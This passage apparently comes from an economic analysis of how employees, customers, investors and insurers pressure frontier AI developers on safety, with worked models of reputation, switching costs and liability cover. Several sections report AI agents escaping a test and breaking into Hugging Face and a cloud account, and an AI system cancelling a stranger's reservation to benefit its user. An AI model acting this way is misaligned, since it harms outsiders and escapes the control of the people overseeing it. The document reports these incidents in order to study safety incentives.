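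Burbano's workers may also have acted out of self-interest, since her follow-up survey suggests they took the charitable gifts as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly and pay what it had promised. AI researchers cannot learn much about how a company will treat them from the fact that it skipped a biosecurity test. The experiments also compared a firm that did good deeds with one that told workers nothing, while the question for AI is how researchers react to a firm they believe is doing harm.

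A good reputation may even make staff behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2020) reports an experiment that employed more than 1,500 people. When the firm told workers about its good works, 24% more of them acted against its interests, for example by shirking. One explanation is that people who feel virtuous in one respect allow themselves to behave worse in another. If that happens at a developer known for safety, its staff may check their own work less carefully.

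### Who leaves for whom

Anthropic, which came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, also seems to be best at attracting and keeping staff. The most quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm that uses its hiring data to help its portfolio companies recruit. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

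SignalFire (2026) did not update these figures for individual AI companies. Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) published the results.

| Company | Recent hires who stayed, 2025 (SignalFire, in Fortune) | Joiners per leaver (Zeki, in Nolan) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki, in Nolan) |
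|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |

In 2025, three people joined Meta for each one who left. Nolan gives no figure for xAI, and SignalFire's 2026 report includes xAI only as part of a group of six AI companies.

Much of Anthropic's lead may reflect growth rather than a reward for caution. A company that loses 10% of its staff in a year and doubles in size has eleven joiners for every leaver. If it loses the same 10% but grows by only 10%, it has two joiners for every leaver. Google DeepMind also has a large staff, which raises the raw count of departures.

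Money also explains some of the movement. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft had made aggressive cash offers, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that he would not match Meta's highest offers and that his staff were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. If he is right, they wanted something besides cash, which could be the company's attitude to safety or shares they expected to rise in value.

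Research freedom may matter more than safety in keeping staff at DeepMind. In 2023 about twelve people joined the company for each one who left, and the ratio has since fallen to about two to one. Over the same period, DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing, delayed some papers by six months and moved researchers onto its commercial product, Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

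The destinations of people who left DeepMind also count against the idea that they moved simply for safety reasons. In the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta ranked below DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

OpenAI's own figures show no obvious penalty for its safety record. The Pragmatic Engineer considered its 67% retention rate normal for a large technology company. Its research staff also kept growing quickly after well-known safety researchers resigned in 2024. The available figures mostly predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether recruits reacted to it. A convincing test would compare how often people accepted similar offers from OpenAI and its rivals before and after July 2026.

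### Resignations over safety

Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he said he left because the company had neglected its safety culture. According to Infobae, he had also disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time.

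In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to Leike's team. The New Yorker later reported that the team received only 1% or 2%, according to Tech Brew. Leike's resignation embarrassed OpenAI but did not secure the promised computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the company lost someone who helped make its models more capable. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on safety. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build systems that could improve themselves. He wanted developers to coordinate and suggested that they might temporarily stop advancing their most powerful models. Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed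 his concerns, according to Curi.

People who think every leading developer is reckless have no better one to join. If they leave the industry, the hiring pool shrinks for every developer, and none gains an advantage by being slightly more careful. Leike's move to Anthropic put more competitive pressure on OpenAI than leaving the industry would have, because it also strengthened a rival.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for OpenAI's product releases, resigned around the beginning of October 2026. He explained in The Atlantic that the company rushed from one release to the next without enough care. According to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*, he wanted developers to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He thought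 specific rules and new laws would not be enough unless the culture changed too.

Not everyone who leaves a safety job is protesting. Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, left the same month but did not publicly blame a dispute over safety. In 2026, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former head of its mission alignment team within a short period. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns against assuming they shared a motive, and Infobae lists illness, cancelled projects and new ventures among the reasons other senior people have left.

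Uncertainty about why employees leave weakens the pressure on the company. If twenty people leave and only two say why, managers can tell themselves, perhaps correctly, that the other eighteen wanted more money or a rest.

### Who remains

A resignation also removes someone who might have objected to the next breach. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline often leave first, although they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed.

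OpenAI may have had this problem in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AI systems as capable as humans, and only about 16 remained. He described them as giving up one by one. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left when he gave this estimate, but Fortune named eight other people who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman.

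Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 researchers would object to a rushed release, and 15 of those 30 resign. Careful people now avoid the company, so only one in ten of the replacements would object. That leaves 16 or 17 objectors, and executives who would have backed down if 30 researchers objected may now go ahead. The wage premium also shrinks, because the company no longer employs the people who needed extra pay to tolerate its conduct.

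Growth can reduce the share of employees who would object to poor safety practices, even if nobody resigns. SignalFire's 2026 report found that AI companies increasingly resemble other large technology firms and are building ordinary sales, marketing and support departments. People who join to sell software may care about safety, but they are less likely to know whether a safety test was adequate.

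A researcher who might resign has more influence than one who has already left, provided that managers believe she might go and don't know how to replace her. Rob Wiblin argues that public criticism of AI companies works partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys".

### Two letters

Researchers who act together can avoid the free-riding problem. Suppose the 100 engineers in the earlier example, who each lose 10 by refusing a job, are asked to sign a letter that commits nobody to refusing unless all 100 sign. If they all sign, each loses 10 but gains 100, so it makes sense to sign. Real letters are rarely so strict, but they let people see how many others will join them before they take much of a risk.

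In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to resign could be. Almost all of them signed the letter that brought Sam Altman back, which warned that they might leave. Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could leave together and keep working on similar models. The following year, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the directors who had replaced most of the old board were more business-minded and that people still competed for jobs at OpenAI.

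The letter is the clearest evidence that staff can force a frontier developer to change course, and they used that power to restore a chief executive whom the board had accused of being dishonest with it. Some signatories may have believed that Altman would also manage the risks better. Even so, restoring him weakened the board, which was supposed to be able to dismiss him. Staff who are powerful enough to punish a company for unsafe conduct can also use that power against directors who try to restrain the company.

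More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, and two employers endorsed it. So many signatures made it harder for managers to dismiss concern about the speed of development as the view of a few malcontents. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, especially when the employer agrees with it. Employer support also makes the letter's effect difficult to judge, because the companies may have changed their minds under pressure or may already have wanted to slow down if their rivals did the same.

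There is clearer evidence of staff pressure affecting OpenAI's politics. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring about this change, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies mainly reflected how fast its technology was advancing. Other people close to AI companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash.

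Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October suggests that it does not give way to staff on everything. Researchers have more power over a developer than almost any customer does. Where employees seem to have influenced OpenAI, they have often used that power to ask it to accept legislation, which someone outside the company can enforce.

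## Customers, business partners and investors

AI developers get their money from customers and investors. Economists have a well-developed theory of how the fear of losing customers keeps a firm honest. They have tested it by measuring how far share prices fall when misconduct comes to light, and the fall depends heavily on whom the company hurt.

### The profit a cheat gives up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if nobody can sue it. In their model, buyers cannot judge quality before paying, but their task is easy in most other ways. They find out the quality afterwards and tell all other buyers at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

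Even these well-informed buyers may get cheated. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of making the good product, an honest firm earns nothing extra by staying in business, so it loses nothing when customers leave. It can then make a quick profit by selling a cheap version at the full price. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, and nobody supplies it.

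The solution is a price above cost. An honest firm then earns a continuing stream of profit, which it forfeits if buyers catch it cheating. The condition is simple if the firm sells the same quantity either way. Write *m* for its profit on each unit, *k* for what it saves per unit by cheating, and *r* for the interest rate over the time between purchases. The future profit is worth *m*/*r*, so the firm stays honest if

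*m* ≥ *r* × *k*.

If cheating saves $40 a unit and the interest rate is 5%, a profit of $2 a unit is enough to keep a firm honest. Customers therefore pay little for honesty, which helps to explain why many economists trust brand names to protect customers. But the calculation assumes that buyers always find out about cheating. If they find out only one time in ten, the firm needs a profit of $20 a unit. If it also discounts the future at 50% instead of 5%, it needs $200.

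High profits attract competitors, and Klein and Leffler argue that firms then compete by spending on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as advertising. This spending works like a deposit that the firm loses if it cheats. An AI developer stands to lose what it spent on its brand, but less of what it spent on chips and data centres, because it could rent or sell them to someone else. A developer that spends more than it earns also has no current profit to lose, although its investors may expect large profits later.

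An important limit of the model for AI safety is that it treats quality as something the buyer experiences, such as a quiet motor or good petrol mileage. A customer who gets a noisy motor leaves to avoid getting another, but a skipped biosecurity test gives customers no such reason to leave.

### What shareholders lose after fraud and after pollution

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so its fall when misconduct becomes public shows how much they expect the misconduct to cost the company. Researchers subtract fines and legal settlements from this loss and treat the rest as damage to reputation, which covers lost sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers.

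For accounting fraud, the reputational loss is very large. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 American firms that federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. The firms lost 38% of their market value on average as the news came out. About a quarter of this loss reversed the overvaluation caused by the false accounts. Legal penalties explained about 9%, and lost reputation the other two thirds, or about $253 million for a firm worth $1 billion.

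The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, so fines alone badly understate what fraud costs a firm. But the reputational figure is the loss left over after the researchers accounted for other causes, and it may include the effect of other bad news, such as the discovery that the managers are incompetent. Every firm in the sample had faced a federal enforcement action, so the study measures what reputation adds when regulators are already investigating fraud. It cannot show how well reputation would work without them.

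Companies that broke environmental rules fared very differently. Their shares also fell, but *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that the loss was about equal to the cost of the legal penalties. The details here come from a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Shares fell by an average of 1.69% after a first report of an allegation. In one calculation, about a fifth of the loss appeared to be reputational damage, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The size of the eventual fine or damages predicted the fall in share value, but the type of harm did not.

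Mirova points out that the sample ends before social media and mainstream sustainable investing, which might have made investors harsher, but newer evidence gives little support for this. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed the original result and repeated the study with more recent cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

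Polluters and fraudsters differ in many ways, so comparing these studies cannot prove that the victim's identity explains the gap. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) came closer in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* by comparing different victims within one system. They studied penalties that British financial authorities announced between 2001 and 2011. The authorities usually said nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine, so investors got all the news at once. From 341 cases, the researchers kept 40 that involved a listed company and had no earlier leak or other news that could distort the results.

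In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable products. Shares in these companies fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. In the other 14 cases, the company had harmed people it did not deal with, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. Shares in these companies rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the company had not cheated its customers.

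This strongly supports the theory's prediction about strangers, but the evidence comes from a small group of fairly mundane offences. Half of the 14 were failures to report transactions. Investors might react differently to a company that had killed people, if only because they would expect customers to be horrified. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders.

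### Whom an AI failure hurts

*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an early version of the environmental study, gives a simple example of third-party harm, meaning harm to people who have no dealings with the firm that causes it. An electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and damages the catch of fishermen downstream. The fishermen cannot punish the company by refusing to buy its metal parts, because they never bought any. Its customers could refuse, but the dumping does not affect the quality of the parts.

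Some AI failures are like selling bad metal parts, while others are like dumping chemicals in the river.

| Failure | Who suffers | Selfish reason for a customer to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A model leaks a customer's data or writes faulty code for it | The customer | Strong |
| Agents escape a test and break into another company | A stranger | Some, because the agents might do the same on the customer's systems |
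| A developer skips a test of whether a model helps to make biological weapons | The public, if someone misuses the model | Very weak |
| An agent harms an outsider in order to help its user | A stranger | None, because the customer benefits |

The last of these has already happened. National Law Review's list of 2026 incidents includes an AI system that cancelled another person's reservation to move its user up a waiting list. The user got what he wanted, and the person who lost the reservation may not have been the developer's customer.

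The attack on Hugging Face mostly harmed third parties. The economist Alex Tabarrok called it "a classic externality", according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had also accessed a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. Most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing in either break-in.

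Customers may still have learned something about the product. Karpoff and colleagues note the argument that customers will doubt the quality of a firm's goods if it falsifies its pollution records. Similarly, a bank might worry that a developer that lost control of its agents during a test could also lose control of them inside the bank. Customers therefore have a selfish reason to care about some harms to third parties. A skipped biosecurity test would give the bank much less reason to worry, because it is little evidence of how well the model handles mortgages.

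A global catastrophe would hurt customers too, but cancelling one subscription barely affects the risk, so each customer has the same reason to free-ride as the engineer who would have to give up pay.

### When users bother to check

Customers can punish developers only for behaviour they notice, and checking takes time and money. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when users of AI decide how closely to watch its developers, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users in the model always use the product, some never do, and others use it as long as their checks show it is safe. Some of those who check do so only occasionally once they have seen enough good or bad behaviour. Developers choose whether to make a safe product or an unsafe one. Over time, both groups copy whichever strategies do best.

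One of the simulations illustrates why checking matters. A developer gets a payoff of 4 in each of ten rounds if the user adopts its product. Making the product safe lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, and the outside penalty for an unsafe product is only 0.1.

- With a user who never checks, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one earns 3.9.
- With a user who checks every time, a safe developer still earns 3.5. An unsafe one earns 3.9 once and then loses the user, which averages 0.39 over the ten rounds.

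Users who check can therefore discipline a developer even when the official penalty is far too small to deter it. But checking stops being worthwhile once it has worked. If every developer is safe, a user gains nothing by checking, so users check less and the unsafe product becomes profitable again. In the simulation, developers settled on safety when the cost of checking was low. When each check cost 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers stopped being careful and most users eventually gave up using AI.

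In Bashir and colleagues' model, an outcome where every user trusts and every developer is safe is stable only if the penalty for being unsafe is larger than the cost of safety. They mean penalties such as fines and liability, so this outcome depends on formal enforcement. Making safety easy to check can partly replace penalties, which is a good argument for publishing the audits that the Accord requires.

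In these simulations, an unsafe product harms its user. The mathematics also covers an unsafe product that is still useful to its user, which could happen when the danger falls mainly on strangers. If the penalty is then smaller than the cost of safety, the model has a stable outcome in which every developer makes an unsafe product and everyone uses it. More attentive customers would not help, because the lack of safety would not hurt them.

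### OpenAI's business after the attack

OpenAI's revenue appears to have kept growing after July 2026. The Business Times reported in mid-August that it had passed $40 billion a year, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion on 29 September. Companies usually calculate such figures by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. The reported figure rose by roughly three quarters in under seven weeks, so fast that the two reports may have measured different things.

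Investors did not seem to be leaving either. In late September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors had not yet agreed to that valuation.

This growth does not show what OpenAI's revenue would have been without the attack. If it would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the attack cost the company $5 billion a year even though revenue grew. Comparing OpenAI with its rivals would not resolve this, because Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations. Customers who wanted a frontier developer with a clean record had fewer alternatives, so fewer would leave even if they disapproved.

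Surveys show widespread distrust. National Law Review cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% thought AI would have consequences people ultimately cannot control. But these people distrust the whole industry, which gives them little reason to move from one developer to another. People can also keep using a product from a company they distrust, as many do with their bank.

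Lawyers urged business customers to protect themselves. Mondaq advised them to review their contracts with AI suppliers and add terms on containment, system shutdown, human approval for sensitive actions and compensation for damage. The advice is sensible, but it does not show that customers acted on it. National Law Review offers similar advice but gives no example of a customer that cancelled a contract or changed supplier.

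Contract terms like these would protect the customer more than the public. A developer that has to compensate a hospital for damage to the hospital's computers has good reason to protect those computers, but not computers belonging to people outside the contract. A customer that knows it will be compensated also has less reason to look for a more careful supplier.

In the clearest change of supplier in the episode, Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after commercial models' safeguards blocked its investigation. According to Jacobs (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, GLM 5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face had an excellent reason to switch and was not punishing carelessness, but a developer watching its sales would have learned that strict safeguards can cost it business.

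### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to punish OpenAI because it had been badly wronged, the whole industry knew, and OpenAI was one of its customers. In late July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two public demands. Constantin (2026) compares them to an invoice in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish the full record of what its agents had done, so that any researcher could study the attack. He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build defences against future attacks. He was not suing or asking for cash.

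The second demand resembles the compensation that let a medieval merchant back into business. It would have given OpenAI a way to make amends that outsiders could easily verify. OpenAI could also afford the sum, which was about 0.25% of the annual revenue reported in August. But Delangue did not attach a threat comparable to the shunning a medieval merchant could expect from his colleagues if he refused to pay. He also described the attack as a problem for the whole industry, which made it harder to blame OpenAI in particular.

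OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand by the end of July. Jacobs suggests that publishing the records would reveal a lot about how its models behave without their usual safeguards, and that paying might create an expectation that it would pay after future incidents. The first concern is fair, because a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. METR's investigators later saw about 1,300 records, which partly served the purpose of the first demand. But OpenAI set the terms of access, and Delangue had wanted the entire research community to see the records.

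Within a day of Delangue's demands, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members work on security using both open and closed models. Hugging Face joined, but OpenAI didn't. OpenAI's absence was not necessarily a punishment, since Jacobs reports no decision to exclude it because of the attack, and companies that give their models away also had commercial reasons to form such a group.

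### The customers who rewarded Anthropic and the one that punished it

A dispute in early 2026 shows that consumers will sometimes change products over a principle. The US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

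Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Its app, Claude, reached the top of Apple's American download chart the next day. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks apps, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that day as the day before.

This counts against the view that customers care only about themselves. Some of these people may have feared surveillance of their own messages, but few can have expected autonomous weapons to be used against them. However, the figures make the damage to OpenAI look larger than it was. Hardly anyone deletes an app on an ordinary day, so a fourfold increase can still be a tiny share of users, and some of them may have returned. They also gave up very little, because the other chatbot was a reasonable substitute and switching takes only a few minutes.

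The Defense Department had much more power than any of them. It was a single buyer with a contract worth up to $200 million, and it could influence other buyers. It used that power to punish Anthropic for keeping a restriction. Customers may punish a developer for following a safety norm if they dislike the norm more than a breach of it. A developer that depends on a few large buyers will pay most attention to what those buyers want.

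### The cost of changing supplier

Most companies cannot switch models as easily as an individual can switch chatbots. A business that has built software around one model may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. Suppose this costs $200,000. Suppose also that the current supplier has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million accident on the customer's own systems, and a more careful rival has a 0.5% chance. Switching would reduce the customer's expected losses by $25,000 a year, so it would take eight years to recover the cost.

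If the accident would hurt only strangers, a customer never recovers the cost of switching developers. A customer that cares about strangers might switch anyway, and one that already uses several models can give the careless developer less work. New customers have no switching costs, so a developer should worry more about the contracts it fails to win than about cancellations. Outsiders rarely hear about those contracts, which is another reason the cost of the Hugging Face attack is hard to measure.

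### What developers tell investors

Nobody can yet repeat the Karpoff studies for OpenAI, because their method requires daily share prices. A privately held company is revalued only when it raises money or arranges a sale of shares, and months of other news affect that price. Google and Meta have daily share prices, but they earn so much from advertising that the effect of an AI safety failure could be hard to distinguish from other causes of a rise or fall.

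Investors also have mixed feelings about a breach. An investor who thinks skipping a test will help a developer beat its rivals may value the developer more highly for it, unless the resulting fines, lawsuits or lost customers would outweigh the gain. The environmental studies suggest that investors pay close attention to fines and very little to the environmental damage itself.

Public share offerings could change this a little, because a company selling shares has to tell buyers about serious risks. Anthropic, for example, warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A general warning like this mainly protects the company, since shareholders cannot easily complain later that they weren't told. It doesn't let investors compare developers' safety work.

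A specific statement would be more useful. If a developer tells investors that it completes certain tests before every release and then skips one, it has misled its shareholders as well as endangered the public. The breach then looks more like accounting fraud than pollution, and the evidence suggests that investors punish fraud severely. But company lawyers know this, so they have good reason to prefer vague statements unless a regulator requires specific ones.

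## What insurers can and cannot demand

Investors may profit when a developer skips a test and beats its rivals, but an insurer has no share in that profit. It collects the same premium whether a model succeeds or fails, and it pays if the model causes an accident the policy covers. Because a liability policy pays for harm to outsiders, an insurer may also have a financial reason to protect people whom customers and investors tend to overlook. It can ask for documents that customers and journalists never see.

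### How underwriting changes behaviour

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work and sometimes do it better. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, describes the insurers' methods.

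An insurer usually starts with a long application form and checks some of the answers. Before covering a landfill, for example, it may send engineers to see how the operator built the site and disposes of waste. It then estimates how likely an accident is and how much it would have to pay, adds costs and profit, and quotes a premium. It may charge less for some precautions, insist on others, and exclude any risk it cannot price. If the customer later makes a claim, the insurer checks the application more closely, and it can cancel the policy and pay nothing if it finds an important lie.

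This power to cancel could make developers more honest. A developer that falsely tells the public it tested a model thoroughly can hope nobody finds out, but if it tells an insurer the same lie, it may lose its cover when it needs to make a claim.

Insurers can also pay for precautions that customers have too little reason to buy themselves. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. It also discourages thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the buyer gains nothing from that, so too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many cars does gain, and insurers often take 20% off the premium of a driver who installs one. An insurer that covered several AI developers might fund safety research for the same reason.

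### When a discount pays for a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs a developer *c* a year. If the developer cares only about money, and nobody else would reward it for being careful, it takes the precaution if

*c* < Δ*P* + Δ*U*.

Here Δ*P* is the fall in its yearly premium, and Δ*U* is the fall in the expected losses it would have to pay itself.

Take an invented accident that would do $10 billion of damage, all of which the developer would legally owe. The chance of the accident is 1% a year, and a better system for containing agents would halve it. The developer has a policy that pays up to $50 million, a typical upper limit for specialist AI cover in 2026. Leaving out the insurer's own costs, the system is worth this much to the developer each year:

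- Saving on the premium: 0.5% × $50 million = $0.25 million.
- Saving on uninsured losses: 0.5% × $9,950 million = $49.75 million.

The developer would therefore spend up to $50 million a year on the system, but the insurer's discount would justify only $250,000 of that, or 0.5%, because the policy covers only 0.5% of the loss. The developer would spend the rest for fear of having to pay the damages itself.

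The insurer could refuse to sell the policy unless the developer installed the system. But the policy is worth only about $500,000 a year, and a company with billions in revenue could easily do without it. If the policy covered the whole $10 billion, the discount would be $50 million and the insurer would have a lot of influence over the developer.

### The cover on sale in late 2026

Nobody sells a policy that large. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose founders include a former Anthropic employee, has the same limit. Armilla, another specialist, has a limit of $25 million, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens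 to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. Testudo, a British insurer, began selling cover in January 2026 for lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI.

Frontier developers can combine several policies, but the total is still small. Allen cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 3% of a $10 billion loss. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage Marsh Risk, also said there was too little cover for every aspect of the risk.

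Insurers and brokers have some reason to overstate the shortage because they want to sell more insurance. But Anthropic also warned investors before its share sale that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

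Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of each.

| Form | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI | Part of the policy |
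|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation | General liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | General liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed work |

Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to use AI exclusions and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Applying does not commit an insurer to using an exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Marsh called the exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposed them.

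Insurers want the exclusions because most existing policies neither mention AI nor rule it out, so insurers may already be covering AI losses they never priced. National Law Review explains that without an exclusion, an insurer would have to accept that risk or stop insuring businesses that use AI.

An exclusion removes cover from careful and careless companies alike, so a company gets no credit for being careful, and Δ*P* in the formula falls to zero. The company's own potential losses rise, which may make it more careful, but only if it expects to pay them.

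Allen thinks many businesses will treat an AI activity they cannot insure as almost forbidden. He compares this to 2012, when oil tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil after the United States cut off their insurance, since tankers cannot dock without it. His prediction is plausible for a hospital or a small firm that wants to use AI. But a frontier developer does not need an insurer's permission to train or release a model, and OpenAI has grown very fast with little insurance against its largest risks.

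### Why catastrophic AI risks are hard to price

Insurers price car accidents well because they have seen millions of them, but they have seen few serious AI accidents. The AI losses so far have so little in common that their average would be almost useless for predicting the next claim. Allen's examples include a payment of 812 Canadian dollars over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million theft using a faked video of executives, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

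Suppose experts think the yearly chance of a certain accident is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. A fair premium for $50 million of cover could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1 million. A cautious insurer will charge close to $1 million. A developer that knows its own risk is low will think this poor value and decline, leaving the insurer with riskier customers. Economists call this adverse selection. The insurer also cannot offer a sensible discount for a safety test if it does not know how much the test reduces the risk.

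Inspection would help, but insurers often cannot access the most capable models. Anthropic, for instance, restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. Allen cites the broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions and outdated public tests leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

More claims will help insurers price ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund policy, but will help much less with a catastrophe that has never happened. Allen estimates that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to grow from a niche product into a mainstream one, and insurers had several large data breaches to learn from.

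Even a risk that insurers understand can be too large to cover if it hits everyone at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. It expects to pay ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely have to pay more than 20 claims, so $200 million is nearly always enough. But suppose the businesses all use the same AI model and the losses come from a single defect. The insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Its average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available.

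Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". The worry is reasonable, because thousands of companies now rely on a few models. What an insurer owes can also depend heavily on the policy's wording. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says it may be unclear whether thousands of actions by AI agents count as one event or many. The answer determines how much the policyholder can claim and how many times it must pay the deductible.

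### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens its reasons to be careful and to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the possible penalty as $30,000. Full insurance would also be a bad deal for them, because seven tenths of the premium would cover losses they could never have paid.

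In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, and *L* is the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. An injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* can lose only *y*, so it may take too little care.

The same thing can happen to an AI developer. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has only $3 billion in assets and no insurance, and the containment system costs $20 million a year. The system prevents $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth installing. But the developer itself would save only 0.5% of $3 billion, or $15 million a year, so it doesn't install the system. It also won't insure the full $10 billion, because a fair premium without the system would be $100 million a year, while its own expected loss is only $30 million.

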